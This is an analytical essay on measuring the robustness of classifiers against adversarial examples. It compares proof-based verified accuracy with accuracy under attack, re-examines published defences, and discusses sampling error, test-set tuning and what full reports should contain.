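Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly larger value usually has the same code, so the network's output is flat apart from sudden jumps, and ordinary gradient attacks cannot work. The defence's developers designed an attack that operates on the codes, trained the network against it and reported 80% accuracy under it. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they ran the network forwards, but replaced each jump with a smooth ramp when they computed gradients. These approximate gradients were still useful, and accuracy fell to 30%. A network adversarially trained without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so the encoding had apparently made the network easier to attack.

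The developers' own results already ruled out an R of 80%. Adversarial examples made for a different network had reduced accuracy to 67%, so R could be at most 67%. Athalye and colleagues treat such a result as a warning sign, because an attack without access to the network's gradients should not beat one with access. They also advise suspicion if a single large step works better than many small ones, if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or if an attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.

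The resizing defence posed a different problem because it changes each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random change is a poor guide to the next. Its developers attacked a small, fixed set of changes and dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random changes at every step. Their attack reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

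PixelDefend uses a second network to clean up each image before classification. Its developers thought attacking the whole system was impractical because gradients shrink to almost nothing over such a long computation. Athalye and colleagues got around this by using an approximate gradient for the clean-up step, much as they had for thermometer encoding.

The re-measured figures are upper bounds too. For Defense-GAN, which cleans up MNIST digits in a similar way, the new attack succeeded on only 45% of the images, leaving an A of 55%. Athalye and colleagues argue that an ideal version of the defence would have 0% accuracy, and that the real one resists their best attack only because it works imperfectly. A better attack might therefore lower the 55%.

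Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients, both of which used adversarial training. They note that Mądry and colleagues, who developed one of these defences, had already run every test on the list of warning signs. Good evaluation was therefore possible with the methods available at the time.

### A second round of re-testing

Two years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. In nine further tests of networks with random components, accuracy was always below the published figure, and the gap exceeded 10 points in seven of them.

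Croce and Hein acknowledge that some of the original papers used only part of the test set. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about three points in either direction, so a drop of less than one point may be due to sampling rather than the attack. Sampling cannot explain drops of 10 points or more.

Poor settings explain part of the overestimate. For the 43 networks trained for the ℓ∞ norm, average accuracy was 54.84% under the most reliable version of ordinary PGD with the cross-entropy loss. An automatically adjusted step size lowered this to 54.00%, switching to the difference of logits ratio loss lowered it to 50.47%, and both changes together lowered it to 48.53%. The choice of loss mattered more on average than the step size.

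More steps would not have helped much. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven different step sizes on well-known MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The loss levelled off after a few steps except with extremely small step sizes, which gave no better final result. A 1,000-step PGD attack may therefore be hardly stronger than one with far fewer steps. Most papers also relied on PGD or something weaker, without adding a different kind of attack that might succeed where PGD fails.

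The corrections changed conclusions as well as figures. At a radius of 8/255, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues from a published 47.04% to 44.04%. Seven of the other 24 networks tested at that radius had higher published accuracy than this network but lower accuracy under AutoAttack. One fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. The papers that introduced these seven networks could no longer claim an improvement over Mądry and colleagues' older network.

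Croce and Hein conclude that several such defences are "significantly less robust" than the network of Mądry and colleagues. This goes slightly too far, because 26.93% and 44.04% are both upper bounds. The defence's R is at most 26.93%, but nobody had proved that the R of Mądry and colleagues' network is higher. The new results refute the claimed ranking but don't prove the opposite one.

For one MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, Croce and Hein also mention a verified accuracy of 93.32%. AutoAttack gave 93.96%, so R lies between those two figures, which are 0.64 points apart. The original paper had reported an accuracy under attack of 96.38%, which is 3.06 points above the verified accuracy. Almost four fifths of that gap came from a weak attack, not the verifier.

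Evaluation has since become more uniform. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, describe AutoAttack as widely used to benchmark the most robust classifiers. A defence that resists only badly tuned PGD is now much less likely to pass as robust. But a standard attack is fixed in advance, and Athalye and colleagues also call for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works. Mangal and colleagues add that accuracy under attack depends on when it is measured, because a better attack may appear later.

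### One name for several quantities

Even a careful evaluation can mislead readers who don't know which quantity a name refers to. The table lists some of the names in use.

| Source | Name | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Tjeng and colleagues | Adversarial accuracy | R |
| Mao and colleagues | Adversarial accuracy | Defined as R, measured as A |
| Croce and Hein | Robust accuracy | A |
| Mangal and colleagues | Empirical robust accuracy | A |
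| *Cascading Robustness Verification* | Empirical robust accuracy, robust accuracy | V |
| *Cascading Robustness Verification* | True robust accuracy | R |

Mao and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as "the ratio of adversarially robust samples in the dataset", which is R. A few lines later, they explain that they compute it with attacks, so the published figures are values of A. The distinction matters little for their networks with certified training, because V is never more than 3.28 points below A. For their PGD-trained networks, the only lower bound is close to zero, so R could be far below A. A reader who applies the definition to the 72.41% for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 would mistake an upper bound for the true value.

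The column also mixes figures from AutoAttack with figures from PGD and the verifier's own adversarial examples, depending on how each network was trained. This matters only for close comparisons. At 8/255, A is 35.93% for the PGD-trained network and 36.02% for MTL-IBP, and the choice of attack could easily account for the 0.09-point difference.

"Empirical robust accuracy" is easier to misread, because two papers use it for opposite bounds. Mangal and colleagues use it for the share of inputs that the network labels correctly even under the best available attack, which is an upper bound on R, while *Cascading Robustness Verification* uses it for the share that a verifier proves robust, which is a lower bound. Its cascade of two verifiers proved 36% of the images robust for one MNIST network. A reader used to Mangal and colleagues' meaning would conclude that R is at most 36%, when the proofs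 show that it is at least 36%.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* also shortens the name to "robust accuracy", which sounds like a property of the network alone, but the figure for the same network ranges from 14% to 36% depending on the verifiers used. The paper acknowledges this and correctly places the true robust accuracy between the verified share and the share that survives PGD. Its main claim, that two verifiers together prove more than either alone, is about V and doesn't depend on the name.

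The word "robust" can also mean two things for a single image. Mangal and colleagues call a network locally robust at an input if no allowed alteration changes the predicted label, whether or not that label is right. By this definition, the earlier classifier that labels every image a cat is locally robust at every test image, although its R is 10%. When they measure accuracy, they avoid this problem by counting only the locally robust inputs that the network also labels correctly. A paper that reported the share of locally robust inputs without this condition could give a figure above the network's clean accuracy.

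### Images without a proof

Describing unproved images as not robust makes a network look worse than the evidence supports. The definitions in *Cascading Robustness Verification* say that a verifier classifies an input as "non-robust" when it fails to prove the input robust. The paper then sorts these inputs into "true negatives", which have an adversarial example, and "false negatives", which do not.

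These names come from medical and statistical tests, where a negative result is a finding, but here it means only that the verifier found no proof. In the paper's example, if the proofs are sound, adding the linear relaxation to the semidefinite verifier moved 14% of the images from "non-robust" to robust, although the network had not changed. There is even less basis for calling an image non-robust when the semidefinite solver failed to converge.

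The same paper later correctly notes that nobody can observe the set of false negatives, and it uses PGD, not the failed proofs, to obtain an upper bound on R. The earlier wording therefore affects how a reader sees the 64% of images without a proof, but not the bounds. Mangal and colleagues warn against inferring an adversarial example from a failed proof, and Tjeng and colleagues call the status of such inputs "undetermined".

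When a complete verifier runs out of time on an image, researchers should count the image as unknown. Counting it as proved could push V above R, and counting it as broken could push A below R. Leaving such images out would hide the gap between V and A. In the earlier example, 600 of the 1,000 images were proved and 120 were unknown. Without the unknown images, V and A would both be 600 out of 880, or 68.2%, although R could still be anything from 60% to 72%.

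Published work often handles time-outs properly. Tjeng and colleagues give a range for R when some images time out, and Gowal and colleagues count unsettled images towards the verified error.

Mao and colleagues less carefully describe adversarial training as giving "good but uncertifiable adversarial robustness". According to a footnote to their results, the evidence is one verifier's failure on ten images per network. That is enough for their comparison of training methods, but another verifier might still be able to prove something about these networks.

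### Comparisons across networks and verifiers

Comparing one network's V with another's A favours the second network, because V can only underestimate robust accuracy and A can only overestimate it. Croce and Hein make such a comparison when they introduce networks with provable guarantees, writing that on CIFAR-10 with large perturbations these are "not yet competitive with the empirical robustness of adversarial training".

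Whether this is right depends on the purpose of the comparison. To find out which networks do better against known attacks, researchers should compare A with A. In the later benchmark of Mao and colleagues, MTL-IBP was level with ordinary adversarial training on that measure at 8/255 and about six points behind EDAC. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has an A of 75.28%, so the statement holds easily for the largest adversarially trained networks. But neither comparison shows which networks have the higher R, because nobody has a useful lower bound for the large ones.

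Comparing V with V is safer, but only if the verifiers are equally strong. Mao and colleagues complain that papers on certified training often copy earlier results instead of running the older methods again, because verification takes so much computation. The earlier papers may have used a different verifier, a shorter time limit or poorly chosen training settings, all of which tend to make the newer method look better.

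We can see how much this matters by comparing MTL-IBP's advantage over plain IBP in the published results with its advantage in the benchmark, which verified both methods the same way and tuned both systematically.

| Dataset and radius | Advantage in V, published results | Advantage in V, benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 points | 0.11 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 points | 0.10 points |
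| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 points | 8.42 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.13 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 points | 7.91 points |

In three of the five settings, more than 70% of the apparent advantage disappeared. In the other two, where the advantage was large, most of it remained. The benchmark changed the verifier and also improved the training, so we can't separate their effects using the table.

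The rankings also changed. For MNIST at a radius of 0.3, CROWN-IBP had the lowest published V of the six methods but tied for second in the benchmark. STAPS, a variant of SABR that uses IBP for only part of the network, fell from third to last. All six benchmark values are between 93.64% and 93.95%, so even the corrected order probably means little.

Certified training trades clean accuracy against V, and Kaulen and colleagues also object that most papers report just one network per method, at whatever balance its developers preferred. Mao and colleagues tuned for V alone, whereas the developers of MTL-IBP tuned for the sum of clean accuracy and V. Most other papers do not report the tuning objective. Ranking such networks by V favors methods whose developers were willing to sacrifice more clean accuracy. The ranking is weak evidence of which method would have the higher V at the same clean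 accuracy.

The proposed remedy is to compare whole curves of the best achievable balances. But Kaulen and colleagues also compare their own curves, which they computed with α,β-CROWN, with published results from other complete verifiers, either Oval or MN-BaB. A difference of a point or less could therefore come from the verifier or its time limit. Complete verifiers with long time limits probably differ much less from each other than from incomplete ones.

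### An attack that ignored the defence

V and A can be misleading even when they come from the same system and the same images, if the attack ignores how the system works. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, study an attacker who puts a square sticker on a traffic sign. The sticker can show anything and be placed anywhere, but it covers only 2.4% of the image.

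Their defence, PatchCleanser, uses 36 square masks to hide parts of the image from the classifier. The masks are arranged so that at least one completely covers the sticker, wherever it is. The classifier first labels the image under each mask separately. If all 36 labels agree, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every other mask in turn. If the label never changes, the defence returns it. If no minority label passes this test, the defence returns the majority label.

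To prove an image robust, the verifier checks that the classifier labels the sticker-free image correctly under all 666 choices of one or two masks. If it does, and an attacker then adds a sticker, some mask hides the sticker completely. Under that mask the image is the same as it was without the sticker, so the classifier gives the right label whichever second mask the defence adds. A wrong label cannot pass the same test, because adding the mask that hides the sticker brings back the right label. The defence therefore always returns the right label.

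Saxena and colleagues trained classifiers on masked images so that more images would pass this check. They tested 2,000 images of German traffic signs. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with the defence in place.

| Training | Accuracy without a patch | V | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| On masked images | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

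The attack used for the last column chose the patch that most misled the classifier without its masks, at one random position per image. Saxena and colleagues list as a limitation that it "targets the undefended model, not the defense". An attacker who knew about the masks could look for a patch that survives the voting and choose where to place it. The attack was probably weak in general, since even the undefended classifier kept 76.6% accuracy under it.

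The 85.7% is thus a valid upper bound on R, but likely too high as an estimate. A better attack could bring it no lower than 60.0% on these 2,000 images, because that share has been proved robust. The paper's main result, the rise in V from 4.8% to 60.0%, doesn't depend on the attack.

Its second comparison is weaker. The 11.1-point improvement in A suggests that the new training makes the system more robust as well as easier to verify. But R lies between 60.0% and 85.7% for the new system and between 4.8% and 74.6% for the old one. These ranges overlap, so the old system could in principle be more robust. A check that fails under one of 666 maskings does not prove that a patch can change the answer, so most of the old system's unproved images might still be safe. An adaptive attack on both systems could settle the question if it brought the old system's A below 60.0%.

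### Different norms and denominators

A proof and an attack can also use different measures of distance. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, studies language models that detect intrusions from descriptions of network traffic. An intruder can alter only some features of the traffic, such as packet sizes and port numbers. The threat model limits the change in each of these features to 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30 after rescaling, which is a limit in the ℓ∞ norm, but the proofs use the ℓ2 norm.

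If an intruder may change each of d features by up to ε, the largest possible change has an ℓ2 length of ε√d. With 14 features and a limit of 0.05 on each, that length is 0.187, so a proof with an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 covers only part of what the intruder can do. It covers all changes of up to about 0.013 per feature. Treating the two figures of 0.05 as the same limit would overstate the protection.

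Li warns that the proofs are not a full guarantee under the ℓ∞ limits, and converts the radii to get the following requirements for the three datasets.

| Dataset | Features the intruder controls | ℓ2 radius needed for 0.05 | For 0.15 | For 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 1.56 |

At the radius converted from the 0.05 limit, V is between 55% and 100% on the first two datasets, depending on the model and settings. A proof at that radius covers every allowed change of up to 0.05 per feature, with the high probability that randomised smoothing provides. The paper's conclusion therefore still holds for the smallest of the three limits.

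The larger limits are harder to reach. The radius that smoothing can prove is

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the size of the random noise, p is a cautious estimate of how often the classifier gives its usual answer on noisy copies, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Li uses 200 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if all 200 agree, p is only about 0.966. With σ = 0.25, the radius then cannot exceed about 0.46, which is below every requirement in the last two columns. No traffic sample could have a proof for those limits at that noise level, however robust the classifier was. More copies or more noise could raise the maximum, although more noise also makes the classifier's task harder.

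The certified region also leaves out some changes that an intruder can easily make. Some features are flags that are either 0 or 1, so switching one is a change of 1, which is well outside the certified radius of 0.15. Li argues that this makes the proofs conservative for such features, but it means that they don't cover an intruder who switches a flag. The threat model excludes that change too, so the proofs are consistent with it, but a real intruder is not bound by the limits of either.

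Li also cites earlier work in which attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against language models used for intrusion detection. Subtracting this rate from 100% would not give an A comparable with the new V, because the proofs apply to a different classifier, the one with smoothing. The denominators may also differ, because the threat model starts from malicious traffic that the classifier has already recognised. If a classifier recognises 90% of malicious samples and an attack succeeds on 60% of those, A is 36% of all malicious samples, not 40%.

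The random resizing defence for ImageNet has the same problem. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues note that this was a share of the images that the network had originally labelled correctly. If the network labels about 78% of all images correctly, as the undefended version does, the figure corresponds to an A of about 26%. The choice of denominator made the defence look better, but the stronger attack reduced accuracy to zero with either denominator.

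## What can be concluded from the two numbers?

Suppose a network has a V of 60% and an A of 72%, as in the earlier worked example. Its robust accuracy on new images is uncertain for two reasons. The first is that nobody knows how many of the unknown images, which make up 12% of the test set, are robust. The second is that the test images are only a sample of the images the network will be given. A larger test set reduces the second uncertainty but not the first.

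### Unknown verdicts and sampling error

The economist Charles Manski calls a quantity partially identified if even an unlimited sample would narrow it only to a range. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1995), he treats this problem separately from sampling error. Missing survey answers are a typical case. If 60% of the people in a survey say yes, 28% say no and 12% don't answer, the share who would say yes could be anywhere from 60% to 72%. A survey ten times as large would give the same range if the same share didn't answer.

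As with missing answers, an extra assumption about the unknown verdicts can narrow the range, but the result is then only as credible as the assumption. In the worked example, the network correctly labels 730 images whose verdict is known, and 600 of them (82%) are robust. If the 120 unknown images were similar, about 99 would be robust and R would be 69.9%. But Bosman and colleagues found that images near the boundary between robust and non-robust are the hardest to verify, so the unknown images probably differ from the rest.

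Sampling error is easier to deal with. If the n test images are a random draw from some population of images, and a share p of them has a certain property, the usual normal approximation gives an error of

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

in either direction at the 95% level. The range for R in the whole population then runs from V minus its error to A plus its error. On 1,000 images, the errors are 3.0 points for V and 2.8 points for A.

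| Random test images | 95% range for R in the population | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.4% to 80.8% | 30 points |
| 1,000 | 57.0% to 74.8% | 18 points |
| 10,000 | 59.0% to 72.9% | 14 points |
| Unlimited | 60% to 72% | 12 points |

With 100 images, sampling error accounts for more than half of the width of the range. With 10,000 images, it adds less than two percentage points, and only a better verifier or a stronger attack can narrow the range much further.

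The normal approximation is poor for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. For the adversarially trained networks in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, the verifier proved none of ten images robust, so the formula would give an error of zero. To generalize from the sample to the population, Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any sample size. It gives an error of √(ln 40 / 2n) at each end, or 4.3 points for 1,000 images. This widens the range in the example to 55.7% to 76.3%.

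Researchers often verify a small sample because verification is slow. According to Mangal and colleagues, studies of randomised smoothing typically use 500 images, 1% of ImageNet's validation set. With that sample size, a V near 40% has a sampling error of more than four percentage points. If computing time is fixed, a researcher has to choose between more images and a longer time limit per image. For example, 10,000 images with a limit of 100 seconds each have the same maximum total time as 1,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The first option reduces the sampling error, and the second usually leaves a smaller share of images unknown.

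Attacks take much less compute than verification, so A can come from a larger sample than V. Both are then valid for the population, although they no longer describe the same images. If V in the example came from 1,000 random images and A from 10,000, the range would be 57.0% to 72.9%.

### Comparing two networks

To compare two networks, we can subtract their ranges. The difference is smallest if the first network's R is as low as its V and the second's is as high as its A, and largest in the opposite case:

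V₁ − A₂ ≤ R₁ − R₂ ≤ A₁ − V₂.

We can therefore tell which of two networks is more robust only if one's V exceeds the other's A. The table applies this test to Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network, whose R on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 lies between 64.41% and 67.69%.

| Compared with | Range for its R | MTL-IBP's advantage in R | Order settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99–56.10% | 8.31 to 11.70 points | Yes |
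| STAPS | 64.21–66.09% | −1.68 to 3.48 points | No |
| Training against PGD | about 0–72.41% | −8.00 to about 67.69 points | No |

MTL-IBP has a higher V and a higher A than STAPS, but it could still be less robust if most of its unknown images had adversarial examples and most of STAPS's were robust. Knowing which images are unknown for each network would not help, because each one could still be robust or have an adversarial example.

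The rule can still give a partial ranking. At 2/255, the ranges determine the order within 12 of the 15 pairs of networks with certified training. IBP is the least robust, followed by CROWN-IBP and then TAPS, which uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP are all more robust than these three, but their order is unknown. At 8/255, the ranges show only that CROWN-IBP is less robust than each of the other five networks. Those five could come in any order, although a table of V alone would seem to rank them.

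These conclusions are certain for the 10,000 test images if the proofs are sound. Whether they hold for new images depends on sampling error. MTL-IBP's lead of at least 8.31 points over IBP should hold, because the error in that figure is about 1.4 points even if we treat the two networks' results as independent. SABR's lead over TAPS is only 0.99 points, less than the corresponding error of 1.3, so it may not hold.

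Treating two networks' results as independent overstates the sampling error in the difference between them, because networks tend to succeed and fail on the same images. On MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues found 9,180 test images on which the verifier proved all six networks with certified training robust, compared with the 6,816 expected if the networks had failed independently. An unusually easy sample therefore tends to raise both networks' figures, which changes the difference less. The exact error depends on how many images the two networks disagree on, so calculating it requires both networks' verdicts for each image.

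MTL-IBP leads the PGD-trained network by 0.07 points on MNIST at 0.3, which is seven images. This would be good evidence that it would also lead on new images only if at most about a dozen images counted towards one of the two figures and not the other.

A claim about a training method needs still more evidence, because retraining the same kind of network gives a different result. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their networks with three random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, so they take a difference from earlier results seriously only if it exceeds 0.5 points. That threshold is lenient, because if two equally good methods each had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, single runs of each would differ by more than the threshold almost half the time.

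### Settings chosen on the test set

All these calculations assume that nobody used the test images to choose the network. But researchers in certified training usually train many networks with different settings, measure each on the test set and report the best. Kaulen and colleagues report that Mao and colleagues needed up to 250 evaluations for a single benchmark, and their own search used 300.

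To see how much this matters, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10, choosing the settings on a random, held-out 20% of the training images instead of the test set. They then verified the resulting networks on the test set, with the same limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The best trade-offs they found between clean accuracy and V were worse than before for all four training methods at 2/255, and almost always worse at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks do on new images. Some of the difference may instead come from having fewer images to train on.

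Choosing the network on the test images can inflate V as an estimate of robust accuracy on other images, even when every proof behind V is sound. Each proof is about one test image, so together the proofs guarantee that R on the test set is at least V, however the network was chosen.

Suppose 300 networks all have a V of exactly 60% over the whole population. On 10,000 random test images, their measured values have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If these values varied independently, the highest would typically be about 61.4%, or about 64.4% with only 1,000 images. Every proof would be correct, but the network with the highest value would have a V of about 60% on fresh images. The real effect is smaller because the networks' results are correlated.

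The selection can also raise A. This does less harm because it only loosens the upper bound, whereas a lower bound that is too high is invalid.

Choosing among random seeds has a similar effect. Mao and colleagues used the same fixed seed throughout, but note that earlier papers trained each network with three seeds and reported only the best result. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of three runs is on average about 0.4 points above the mean. Kaulen and colleagues ran each combination of settings once during their search and acknowledge that some could reach the final selection by luck. When they retrained the selected combinations, some were worse than others in both clean accuracy and V, and so no longer belonged among the best.

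A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the settings on images set aside from training and using the test set only once, at the end. The published figure is then lower than those of competitors who tune on the test set, which may explain why such tuning persists.

### The case for relying on verified accuracy

Researchers disagree about which of the two numbers should guide a decision. Mangal and colleagues argue for V, which they call verified robust accuracy, mainly because a proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

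They turn this into a theorem about populations. Let F be the network and F* the function that gives the true label. An adversary changes each image x by some δ within the radius, and may choose δ at random and differently for each image. The theorem says that the network's accuracy on the altered images is at least its V over the original population. The argument has three steps:

- The accuracy on altered images is the probability that F(x + δ) = F*(x + δ). If small changes never alter the true label, this equals the probability that F(x + δ) = F*(x).
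- For each image, the adversary can do no worse damage than the worst allowed change, so this probability is at least R.
- R is at least V, because the verifier is sound.

The first step needs two assumptions. Any two images in the population with different true labels must be at least 2ε apart, and no change within the radius may alter the true label of an image. At a radius of 8/255, two CIFAR-10 images of different classes would have to differ by at least 16 brightness steps in some pixel value. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that standard datasets meet the separation condition. Without these assumptions, a network's prediction could be provably constant around an image while the true label changed, and the proof would then show that the network is wrong on some of those inputs.

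The theorem uses the value of V for the whole population, so a V measured on test images still has sampling error. It also assumes that the adversary starts from images drawn from the same population as the test images. An adversary who picks the images on which the network is weakest can lower its accuracy much further.

Verification can also protect individual predictions after deployment. The system runs the verifier on each incoming image and answers only if the verifier finds a proof. Mangal and colleagues show that if the incoming image is within ε of some original, the answer is the one the network would have given for the original. No value of A gives this guarantee for a single prediction. The system's answer may still be wrong, since the network also makes mistakes on unaltered images.

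An attacker can still make such a system refuse to answer by moving an image to a point where the check fails. V at radius ε doesn't rule this out, because the check covers all changes of up to ε from the altered image, and some of those lie up to 2ε from the original. If the network is robust to all changes of up to 2ε from the original, a complete verifier with enough time will find a proof for every altered copy within ε. A developer who wants to know how often the system will answer correctly under attack should therefore use V at radius 2ε, which is usually much lower than V at ε.

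### The case for relying on attack accuracy

However, a user may care more about how a network performs against the attackers it is likely to face. Mangal and colleagues themselves report the main objections, which are that the usual threat model is too weak, because real attackers need not keep each pixel within ε, and also too strong, because it gives the attacker complete control over the input. They concede that developers deploy vulnerable networks anyway and have not widely adopted defences with proofs.

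The objection to the radius applies to A as well. AutoAttack also keeps each change within ε and has full access to the network, so a high A at 8/255 is no more evidence of robustness to stickers or rotations than a high V is. The objection is a reason to test against other kinds of change, for which an attack is often easier to build than a verifier. Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement, and that some methods developed for small changes carry over to other kinds. For example, a verifier can cover rotations by limiting the angle instead of the change to each pixel.

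A better argument for A is that V can badly understate the robustness of a network whose training didn't make it easy to verify. In the survey by Li and colleagues, complete verification and strong attacks such as PGD ranked small and medium-sized adversarially trained networks in the same order. If that holds for larger networks, A is a reasonable guide to which is more robust, even where V is close to zero. But Croce and Hein's re-testing changed the order of several published defences, so the reliability of a ranking by A depends on the attack used.

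Clean accuracy also favours networks trained only against attacks. Suppose that a share q of all inputs comes from an attacker who finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. A network's overall accuracy is then

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · R.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the EDAC network of Mao and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 78.95% and an A of 42.48%, but no useful V. The MTL-IBP network has a clean accuracy of 54.28% and an R of at most 36.02%. Even if the EDAC network's R were zero, it would give more correct answers than MTL-IBP if q was below 40.6%. If its R were close to its A, it would do better at every q. At 2/255, the limit on q is 12.7% for the same comparison between the PGD-trained network and MTL-IBP. A user who expects few attacks can therefore choose the network that lacks a proof without knowing its R.

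The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. The average over all inputs is a poor guide for a system in which an attacker needs to succeed only once, or in which one wrong answer could cause serious harm. In such a system, a network that might have an R of zero may be unacceptable however well it does on ordinary images.

Mangal and colleagues argue that, in principle, users should not have to make this choice. They cite a proof that, for any population that meets their separation condition, some function labels every image correctly, is robust and can be verified with a simple Lipschitz check. They admit that such a function may be hard to learn and may need a larger network than robustness alone would. Their argument shows that the loss of clean accuracy is not inevitable, but it still occurs in the networks available today.

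A low A is enough to reject a network, while a high A is a reason to investigate further. A user who needs a guarantee for a given radius has to rely on V, but one who can accept some risk may reasonably rely on an A measured with a strong, adaptive attack.

### What a full report contains

Readers can make these calculations only if a paper gives enough detail. The most useful summary is a count of all test images by verdict, because it gives clean accuracy, V, A and the gap and leaves no doubt about the denominator. For the MTL-IBP network of Mao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a full report would look like this:

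| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Norm and radius | ℓ∞, 2/255 |
| Images | All 10,000 test images |
| Mislabelled without alteration | 2,118 |
| Broken | 1,113 |
| Unknown | 328 |
| Proved | 6,441 |
| Verifier and time limit | MN-BaB, 1,000 seconds per image |
| Attack | PGD, plus the adversarial examples that MN-BaB found |
| Training runs | One, with a fixed seed |
| Images used to choose the settings | The test images |

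A researcher who tests only some of the images should report how many and how they were chosen. The first 100 images of a test set are as good as a random sample if the file is in random order.
Selecting 100 images that the network labels correctly does not give an equivalent sample.

The verifier's time limit also means little without the hardware. Kaulen and colleagues, for example, ran α,β-CROWN on an Nvidia H100 GPU and 14 CPU cores. To interpret the attack's result, a reader needs to know the number of steps and restarts, the loss, and whether the evaluator adapted the attack to the defence.

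Publishing the verdict for each image, together with the adversarial examples, would also let other researchers pool their results with the existing ones, calculate the sampling error of a comparison, and spend their computing time on the 328 images whose robustness is still unknown.
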